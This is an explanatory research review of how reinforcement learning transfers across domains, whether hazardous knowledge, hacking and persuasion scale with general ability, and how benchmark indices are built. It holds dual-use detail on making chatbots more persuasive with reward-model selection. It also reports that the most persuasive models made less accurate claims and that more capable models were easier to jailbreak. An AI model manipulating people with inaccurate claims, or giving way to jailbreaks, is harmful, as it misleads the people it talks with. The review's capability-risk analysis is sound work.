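Both copies became much better at mathematics, but only reinforcement learning improved programming, and imitation badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. This is probably because reinforcement learning changes a model less. It works on text the model already tends to write, whereas imitation trains the model to adopt another writer's habits. On one word puzzle, Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 15 tokens in the answer, compared with 390 for imitation. *SWE-RL* (2025) reports the same contrast when the training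 is on programming. Reinforcement learning on real software issues improved a 70-billion-parameter model on five other kinds of test, including mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning lowered its scores.

Training a model on mathematics can greatly improve its programming. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Its score on the 164 programming problems that OpenAI wrote to test the original Codex rose 24.4 percentage points, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training contained almost no programming.

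The mathematics itself may account for little of the gain, though. Yin and colleagues trained another copy on ordinary chat requests and rewarded it for answers that a second model predicted people would prefer. That copy scored 82.3% on the programming problems and did almost as well as the first copy on most of the mathematics tests, so reinforcement learning on quite different material produced nearly the same gain.

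Some fields benefit much less than others from training on a different field. In the Guru study, Cheng and colleagues trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one field at a time. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training came from another field. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables improved substantially only with training on the same kind of problem. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered the first three fields heavily, giving reinforcement learning more knowledge to draw on. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of each field the pretraining text contained.

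Even within mathematics and programming, training in other fields raised scores on easy tests more than on hard ones. Training on harder problems didn't fix this, and it may improve a model's mathematics while weakening its programming. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on difficult mathematics, it scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% after training on a mixture of difficulties. But its score on the Codex problems was 73.1% instead of 82.3%.

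*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly compared six fields, using 1,000 training questions from each. Mathematics was among the worst sources of transfer. Training on it raised scores on simulation tasks by 5.0 percentage points, while training on tables raised them by 14.6. This seems to conflict with the Guru result that simulation needs its own training data. The two projects used different models and tests, so which fields help which others probably varies with the setup.

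Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the most pessimistic results in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 public models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields that the training covered and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere, but the changes differed hugely between models. They also trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on mathematics helped with programming, but neither mathematics nor programming helped with medical, legal or financial questions.

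The models' different starting points may explain part of the disagreement. The small model in Hu and colleagues' main experiment had already learned from the outputs of a strong reasoning model, so it may have made the easy gains before the experiment began. Huan and Yin and their colleagues started with base models, which had much more room to improve. A developer who adds more mathematics training to a mature model should probably expect less spillover than they found.

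These experiments all used single questions and answers, but the newest models work as agents. Yao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that types commands into a computer terminal. After it had learned from 78,000 demonstrations, they gave it reinforcement learning on about 800 tasks in only two categories, debugging and system administration. They then tested it on about 300 new tasks in eight categories. Its overall success rate rose from 32.3% to 49.2%, with gains in every category.

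The agent's success rate on security tasks, which the reinforcement learning had left out, rose from 21.9% to 46.9%. Those percentages are consistent with solving 7 of 32 tasks before and 15 after, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The tasks ran in synthetic environments, and success on them doesn't mean the agent could attack a real system. Still, the result is a direct example of training on ordinary computer work improving a security score.

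### Why habits carry over better than facts

Yao and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly teaches an agent how to organise skills it already has. They listed 60 low-level skills, such as writing a search command or installing a package, and used another AI model to record which ones the agent used on 589 tasks. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning were still rare afterwards, but the agent combined skills differently for a particular task.

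They also tried to use the record of each attempt to predict whether it had succeeded. A perfect predictor would score 1.0 on their measure, and guessing would score 0.5. Predictions based on the list of skills in the attempt scored only about 0.55. Predictions based on habits, such as checking the result before finishing or repeating a failed command, scored 0.74.

Good agents check their work, but checking may not be what transfers. When Yao and colleagues added a reward for checking, the agent checked more often but didn't solve more tasks. A penalty for repeating the same fruitless step did help, so knowing when to abandon a failed approach may matter more.

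Habits of this kind are useful in almost every field. Qu's review of earlier work mentions four that help models improve under reinforcement learning: verifying a result, backtracking from a mistake, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the desired result. All four can be used in mathematics and programming, and also in planning a crime such as burglary.

Researchers have also looked for the cause inside the models. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) identified internal features that seemed to cause the transfer and switched them off. In two trained models, scores fell by about 24 points on a test of logical reasoning and by 12 to 18 points on questions about the everyday physical world. The researchers had not used either test to find the features. Strengthening the same features in the original models raised scores by at least 23 points. The researchers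 measured these effects on selected questions where the transfer mattered most, so the effect on a whole test would be smaller.

Training on checkable problems is an inefficient way to teach facts, however, because a pass-or-fail check gives the model very little information. Suppose a model must guess among 10,000 equally plausible answers to a question. It needs about 10,000 attempts to get one reward, and that reward teaches it a single fact. A few sentences of pretraining text could teach it the same fact.

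The test results mostly fit this. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on mathematics and the model trained on programming both got worse at knowledge-heavy questions. Yin and colleagues' mathematics training left their model's GPQA score unchanged at 43.4%. Huan and colleagues' model gained 15 points on the same test, but it was more than three times as large and may have had more scientific knowledge to reason with.

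None of these experiments tested tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and rarely write down. Training on mathematics or code probably wouldn't provide it. An automatic check can't easily reward it either, because someone would have to repeat an experiment in a laboratory to test the model's advice about it.

Better habits can partly make up for missing facts if the model has a search tool. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by looking things up. The agent improved mainly in how it used the information it found, and much less in what it searched for. Such an agent needs to know fewer facts in advance, provided it can find them in written sources.

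### Adding skill or bringing it out

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills or only brings out skills it already had from pretraining. The usual test gives the original and the trained model *k* attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Chen and colleagues used this measure, called pass@k, to evaluate Codex. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable, the original should catch up as *k* grows.

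*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that original models often catch up given enough attempts, and it became the main reference for the sceptical view. *What Broke & Why* reports a small version of the same pattern in its own training. First-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. The model got better at choosing its best approach but lost some variety in the approaches it tried.

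Cheng and colleagues describe stranger evidence for the same conclusion. In some experiments, models improved after training on a single example, or with rewards that were random or deliberately wrong. A random reward can't teach a model mathematics, so the ability must have been there already. These effects are strong in the Qwen family of models and much weaker in others. Yin and colleagues' models were also mostly from the Qwen family, and most of their gains in mathematics and code came within the first 1,000 training prompts, which is very little material for learning to program.

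Other experiments seem to show new skill. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that, after reinforcement learning, did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. It also solved the kind of questions that the researchers had removed from training because the original model never got them right. However, sixteen attempts is fairly few, and the original model might have caught up if given hundreds.

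Zhai and colleagues allowed 64 attempts per question. On 100 questions that required one search to build on the result of another, the original agent could solve 77 and the trained agent 81. On 100 mathematics problems without tools, both solved 84. They conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do when a task needs several dependent steps. The evidence for that is thin, because the trained agent solved five questions the original could not and failed one the original could, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same questions is more convincing, since nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after fine-tuning.

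Cheng and colleagues found evidence both for and against the idea that training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. On AIME 2024, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, but the original 32-billion-parameter model never did. On logic-grid puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining text, both trained models solved problems that the originals could not. Changing the amount of randomness in the models' answers also changed their pass@k scores (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts), so pass@k is a rather unreliable measure of which abilities a model has.

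Qu argues that the dispute has no general answer because the effect depends on what the model can already do. If it occasionally finds full solutions, reinforcement learning makes them common. If it has the component skills but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, provided a few attempts succeed. If a component is missing, reinforcement learning by itself will usually fail. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this with controlled experiments in which success within 128 attempts improved only when the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

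*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning creates new capability when developers combine it with search, interaction with an environment, or new information, rather than through reward alone. This applies particularly to agents. For example, a coding agent that runs a program and reads the error message receives information that was never in its pretraining text.

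Qu's account fits the evidence best, and it makes the distinction between adding abilities and eliciting existing ones less important. A solution that a model would write once in 100,000 attempts is technically present, but hardly anyone would ever see it. In Qu's experiments, one model solved 3% of problems within 64 attempts before reinforcement learning and 38% afterwards. Nobody can prove that the model had no chance of producing the extra solutions before training, but they were out of practical reach.

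For misuse, the difference between a new skill and a more reliable old one matters when the person can check the answers. A program can test whether an exploit works, so if the original model succeeds 0.1% of the time, a criminal could run it 1,000 times and have a 63% chance of at least one success. Someone who wants laboratory advice can't try 1,000 answers, so for them a rise from 0.1% to 50% is as good as a new skill, even if the original model could already produce each correct answer occasionally.

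## Whether hazardous skills rise with general ability

Most training experiments on transfer used small models, and outsiders mainly have test scores for the leading ones. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, so researchers have asked whether hazardous skills follow the same pattern.

### One number for many skills

Psychologists noticed such a pattern in people long ago. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that scores on quite different mental tests rose and fell together, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" lay behind them. Researchers now apply the same mathematics to AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. The simplest version is the one-factor model:

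*score(m, d) = a_d · g_m + b_d + e(m, d)*

Here *m* is an AI model and *d* is a domain such as programming. The model's general ability, *g_m*, is a single number used for every domain. The slope *a_d* is how many points a score in the domain rises per unit of general ability. The constant *b_d* is the predicted score when general ability is zero, so it is higher for easier tests. The residual, *e(m, d)*, is the part of the score that general ability doesn't account for. It includes luck and anything that makes the model unusually good or bad in that domain.

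Suppose researchers have estimated from many models that programming scores follow 10*g* + 20, science scores 8*g* + 30 and hacking scores 12*g*. They then test four new models whose general ability they know from other benchmarks. The predicted score is in brackets after each actual one:

| Model | General ability | Programming | Science | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 31 (30) | 37 (38) | 13 (12) |
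| B | 2 | 39 (40) | 47 (46) | 23 (24) |
| C | 3 | 50 (50) | 53 (54) | 51 (36) |
| D | 4 | 61 (60) | 62 (62) | 49 (48) |

Eleven of the twelve scores are within a point of the prediction. The exception is model C's hacking score, which is 15 points above it. C hacks slightly better than D, which is more capable overall, and about as well as the formula predicts for a model with a general ability of 4.25.

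Researchers can't observe general ability directly, so they often estimate it with principal component analysis, which puts all the tests on the same scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. If this sum, called the first component, explains 80% of the variance, then knowing each model's value on it still leaves 20% of the variation in scores unexplained.

### How much one number explains

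Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks, which included tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component of these scores explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component mainly reflected mathematics and programming, and the third reflected programming.

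The 77 models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in a similar way. Within a family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation, so each tenfold increase in computation added about the same amount of ability. Families differed in how much ability they gained from the same computation. Ruan and colleagues call these relationships observational scaling laws because they come from comparing existing models instead of training new ones.

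Ruan and colleagues also used the laws to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. They found that several abilities thought to appear suddenly followed smooth curves, which they could fit using small models alone. A forecaster still needs some scores on the skill in question.

The share of variation in benchmark scores that one factor explains depends on the sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half, using only benchmarks from 2023 or later.

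The share may also have fallen over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component of four tests explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from the period when reasoning models arrived. Developers beginning to specialise could explain such a fall, but four models are far too few to establish it.

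### Tests of hazardous knowledge

The most direct evidence on hazardous skills comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), although the study's aim was to identify which "safety" benchmarks merely measure how capable a model is. A company could present a higher score on such a benchmark as progress on safety when it had only built a stronger model. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They used 12 ordinary benchmarks to estimate the general ability of 26 chat models, then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order.

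One of the safety benchmarks was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Its makers avoided publishing dangerous information by asking about knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of it. Ren and colleagues report negative correlations for WMDP, but only because they reversed the scores so that knowing less counted as safer. With the sign turned back, the correlations are:

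| WMDP subject | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemical security | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.82 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same material. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.68 with one another. Hazardous knowledge therefore correlated with general ability about as strongly as anything Ren and colleagues measured.

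Ren and colleagues also tested the models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Resistance correlated negatively with general ability (−0.28 to −0.43), so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since added other safeguards, but the result shows that resistance doesn't automatically improve with ability.

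A high WMDP score is weak evidence of danger. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) explains that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score may be unable to combine its knowledge into the necessary sequence of steps. Human scores also show how little the test resembles practical work. Experts get 43.3% of the chemistry questions right and the best model 80.9%, according to *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. A chemist usually knows one part of the field well, while a model has read about all of it, so the gap is little help in judging which of them could make a dangerous compound.

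### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Models released far apart are hard to compare because benchmarks become too easy within a few years and developers rarely run old ones on new models. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to allow such comparisons. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but that is enough to link models that were never tested on the same benchmark, through other models that share benchmarks with them.

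The index uses an S-shaped curve, since no score can go below 0% or above 100%:

*score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))*

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Apart from the curve, this is the same as the one-factor model, with *C* as general ability, *α* as *a_d* and −*αD* as *b_d*. A program estimates all the values together from the scores, without using release dates or training costs.

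The units of capability are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing models in this range, but less useful for models much weaker or stronger.

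Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, but it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

Epoch AI found a second component in its data that rises with skill at agentic tasks and falls with skill at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The component was only borderline statistically significant, but it fits Anthropic's known priorities.

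The Policy Lab's index replaces the single number with four, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. The four numbers predicted held-out scores better than one number did. WMDP's biology and chemistry questions fell in the scientific group with graduate-level exams, not in the agentic group. The data covered only 6% of the possible combinations, and the researchers had to add assumptions before their runs produced the same four groups. Still, the result is a reason not to treat WMDP scores as a measure of a model's agentic ability.

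The ECI is also an incomplete measure of hazardous skills because it contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, so a low ECI does not show that a model is harmless.

### Why scores can rise together without transfer

A high correlation between hacking and general ability does not show that hacking is a by-product, because two different situations would produce the same scores. Epoch AI calls them the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it raises all the scores. In the contingent world, each skill needs its own work, but scores still rise together because customers want many skills and developers pay for all of them.

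Suppose three developers spend $1 million, $10 million and $100 million on training, and each puts 5% into security exercises that improve only hacking. The biggest spender's model will be the best at hacking and the best overall, and the smallest spender's will be the worst at both. Hacking and general ability will be perfectly correlated, even though general training did nothing to improve hacking. All of the improvement in hacking comes from the last term in the sum *baseline + spillover + targeted gain*.

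Neither the purely deep view nor the purely contingent view is correct. Yao and colleagues' terminal agent got better at security tasks after practising only debugging and system administration, which shouldn't happen if the contingent view is entirely right. The purely deep view can't account for the Claudiness component, which Epoch AI regards as slight evidence for the contingent view.

Deliberate training also explains some results better than others. The models in Ren and colleagues' study came out well before Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were training for security skills, and few developers would set out to teach a model about chemical weapons. Developers do want models that know chemistry, though, and WMDP's questions are deliberately close to ordinary science. The correlations are therefore decent evidence that models acquire hazardous knowledge along with wanted knowledge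 in the same subject, but much weaker evidence that they acquire it by getting better at, say, mathematics.

Similar tests and similar training data can also produce high correlations. At least eight of the 12 benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used to estimate general ability are multiple-choice, like WMDP, so a model that is good at ruling out wrong answers scores higher on both WMDP and those benchmarks. One of them, MMLU, also includes questions on virology, chemistry and computer security. Krakauer points out that most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores rise together without any shared mechanism.

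Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, but warns that samples spanning many years inflate such figures. Almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025. A fairer check would compare models of similar age and overall strength, but there are rarely enough of those.

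### Persuasion, where size matters less

Political persuasion, which can help a health campaign or a covert propaganda operation, is a dual-use skill that depends less on model size. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between participants a model had tried to persuade and a control group.

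The researchers could separate the effect of size from the effect of post-training because they gave many open-weight models the same basic conversational training. They also tried several ways to make models more persuasive on purpose:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training computation | 1.59 |
| A hundred times more training computation | 3.19 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
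| Choosing replies with a reward model, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Imitating earlier persuasive conversations | 0.26 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.43 |

The reward model was a separate system, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked one. The gain from imitation was too small to distinguish from zero.

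Persuasion rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. The models' computation differed more than ten-thousandfold, which implies a gap of over six points between the smallest and the largest. But among commercial models with different post-training, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger. Ho and colleagues also rated GPT-4.5 above GPT-4o in general capability, though updates to GPT-4o may have narrowed that gap.

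Targeted methods can make up for a model's small size. Using the reward model raised the persuasive effect of an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone running a propaganda campaign could therefore get much of the effect without access to a leading model, though they would need the data to train a reward model.

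The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them must have come from OpenAI's post-training. But Hackenburg and colleagues don't show that OpenAI was trying to make the model persuasive. It may have wanted a more informative or more pleasant assistant. In that case, the largest gain in the table was also a by-product, but of post-training instead of size. The experiment is good evidence that size is a poor guide to persuasion among leading models, but it doesn't show that developers have to target persuasion deliberately to increase it.

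The most persuasive models filled their arguments with checkable claims, and this often made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that similar prompts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT considerably less persuasive.

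### What an unusual score can reveal

The one-factor model is most useful for finding models that are off trend in a domain. To find them, Epoch AI calculates a second ECI from the benchmarks in one field. *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160, which is as good at mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. By this measure, Claude models have been consistently better at software engineering than their general scores predict. They have been worse than predicted at mathematics, although *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) puts the mathematics scores of two recent versions within a point of their general scores. A separate index for cybersecurity puts Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities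 overhyped?* (2026).

Models can also fall below the trend. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four open-weight models on WMDP's chemistry questions. The two that specialise in code scored 64.6% and 65.9%, while the two general models scored 73.3% and 76.5%. The specialised models probably learned less chemistry because their developers favoured code.

Other low scores are harder to explain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a score of 62.4% for Beam on the same questions, compared with 77% to 78% for three competing models. If Beam is about as capable as they are overall, that is a large negative residual. Its developer might have removed hazardous chemistry from the training text, included less science of every kind, or trained the model to avoid such questions. Any of these would lower the score, and the residual would look the same.

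A high score is just as ambiguous on its own. A model might be ahead of the trend in hacking because its developer trained it to hack, because its programming had become reliable enough for a little security practice to improve its hacking, or because the testers gave it better tools or more attempts.

An ordinary score doesn't rule out deliberate training either. The formula compares models only with one another, so if every leading company began security training at the same time, all their models' hacking scores would rise and none would stand out. Epoch AI also scales each field's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so nobody can use these indices to check whether hacking has improved faster than mathematics.

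## General models against systems built for one purpose

Test scores rarely show whether a developer intended a model to have a skill. In programming and mathematics, however, companies have built both general-purpose models and systems designed for a single contest, so the two approaches are easy to compare. General-purpose models overtook the early specialised systems in both fields. In biology, specialised systems still lead at several tasks, including some dangerous ones.

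### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual programming contest for school students. Contestants attempt six problems worth 100 points each and earn partial credit for solving easier versions of a problem, called subtasks. They can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

In 2024 OpenAI entered a specialised system called o1-ioi. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the company's account of the project, explains that it started from o1, a general model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, and its engineers designed a procedure for the contest:

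1. The model writes 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. It writes further programs that generate random test inputs and check that the inputs are valid.
3. The system runs every candidate on 256 of these inputs and groups together the candidates that give identical outputs.
4. It ranks the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for errors, which the engineers tuned on problems from earlier olympiads.
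5. It submits the top candidate from the top group for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest.

o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned about 156, so the selection procedure was worth almost 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, the score rose to 362, slightly above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model could write gold-medal programs, but the procedure often failed to pick them out.

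OpenAI also tried the same problems on o3, a later general model, without any of this machinery. It gave o3 each problem whole, collected 1,024 answers to each, and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, enough for a gold medal.

OpenAI also simulated contests on Codeforces, a website where strong programmers compete for a rating:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
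|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, and three-quarters of that gain came from the procedure. o3 was rated another 510 points above the specialised o1. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a contestant with a 510-point lead wins about 95% of the time.

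o3 had also picked up part of the engineers' procedure by itself. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two outputs. According to OpenAI, nobody designed this habit, which emerged from reinforcement learning. o3's advantage extended to ordinary work, too. It beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points on a set of 500 real software issues, where a procedure built around olympiad subtasks would have been useless.

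This was not a clean test of generality, because OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing than o1 and ran it on the problems after the event, whereas o1-ioi competed live. Programming was probably a large share of o3's training, though the paper doesn't give the figure. The result is good evidence that hand-built contest procedures go out of date quickly, but much weaker evidence that a model can become an excellent programmer without training for it.

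But hand-built procedures soon came back. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used one to reach the gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight general model from OpenAI. Their method was much like o1-ioi's. It generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each in turn. The method did not change the model itself, so researchers in this field would call it elicitation.

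A year later, some of the same researchers at the chip company NVIDIA went further. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, collected 22,000 past contest problems and had another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write 1.2 million worked solutions. They trained a small general model on these and then gave it reinforcement learning. They also built a procedure that submits ten programs, uses the scores to write better ones, and repeats this for five rounds. The small model's score on the 2025 olympiad rose at each stage:

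| Stage | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Original general model | 130 |
| After training on worked solutions | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 |
| With five rounds of feedback | 468 |
| Gold-medal threshold | 438.3 |

A much larger model, with 550 billion parameters, was specialised for the 2026 olympiad and run during the contest. It scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant.

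The NVIDIA system won by specialising, but it depended heavily on general models. It began as a general model, and another one, GLM-5.2, wrote its worked solutions. With one attempt per problem, GLM-5.2 still did better on the 2025 olympiad than any of NVIDIA's specialised versions (66.0% of the points, against 59.4% for the best). The adjustments that Ficek and colleagues made for the 2026 contest mattered little. Their standard procedure averaged 521.72 on the same problems, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8 across five runs, so the 14 points gained with the adjustments could easily be luck.

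### The mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems that the company used on the 2024 problems.

AlphaProof handled most subjects. It combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind Google DeepMind's programs for chess and Go. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People have written few proofs in Lean, so the company fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems into it from ordinary language. For weeks, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove formal statements, and it trained on each proof that passed the check. Training continued during the contest, on variations of the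 contest problems.

AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry by pairing a language model, trained on artificial examples, with a program that works out the logical consequences of a diagram.

Together the systems solved four problems perfectly and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem in the contest, which only five of the 609 human contestants solved, but it solved neither combinatorics problem. Experts also had to translate every problem into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

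General models removed most of these limits within a year. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a version of Gemini read the 2025 problems as the students did, wrote ordinary proofs within the time limit and scored 35 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI's experimental reasoning model also scored 35, without tools or internet access.

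Both companies worked deliberately towards their results, though OpenAI's model was less specialised. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge that Google DeepMind gave this version of Gemini extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of high-quality solutions, and hints on how to approach olympiad problems. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the blogger Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei crediting general-purpose reinforcement learning and extra computation when the model was answering. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had not specifically trained the model on olympiad tasks. Even so, a three-person OpenAI team spent two months working towards the medal, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

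### The mathematical research of 2026

In 2026, general models moved from school contests to famous open problems. The first major result concerned a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946: among *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? The best known arrangements gave only slightly more than *n* pairs, and Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows no faster than *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* increases. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

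OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, and says it was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor targeted at this problem. The proof uses advanced tools from algebraic number theory, which hardly anyone expected to be relevant to a question about distances between points. A specialised geometry program would have been unlikely to use them.

In August, an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis holds that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, and mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* describes how an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to try to prove the whole hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When he told it to try again,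 it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and raised the proven share to 67.2%. The employee's later messages were mostly encouragement.

In September, OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof consists of millions of lines of Lean and fills more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved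 the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026).

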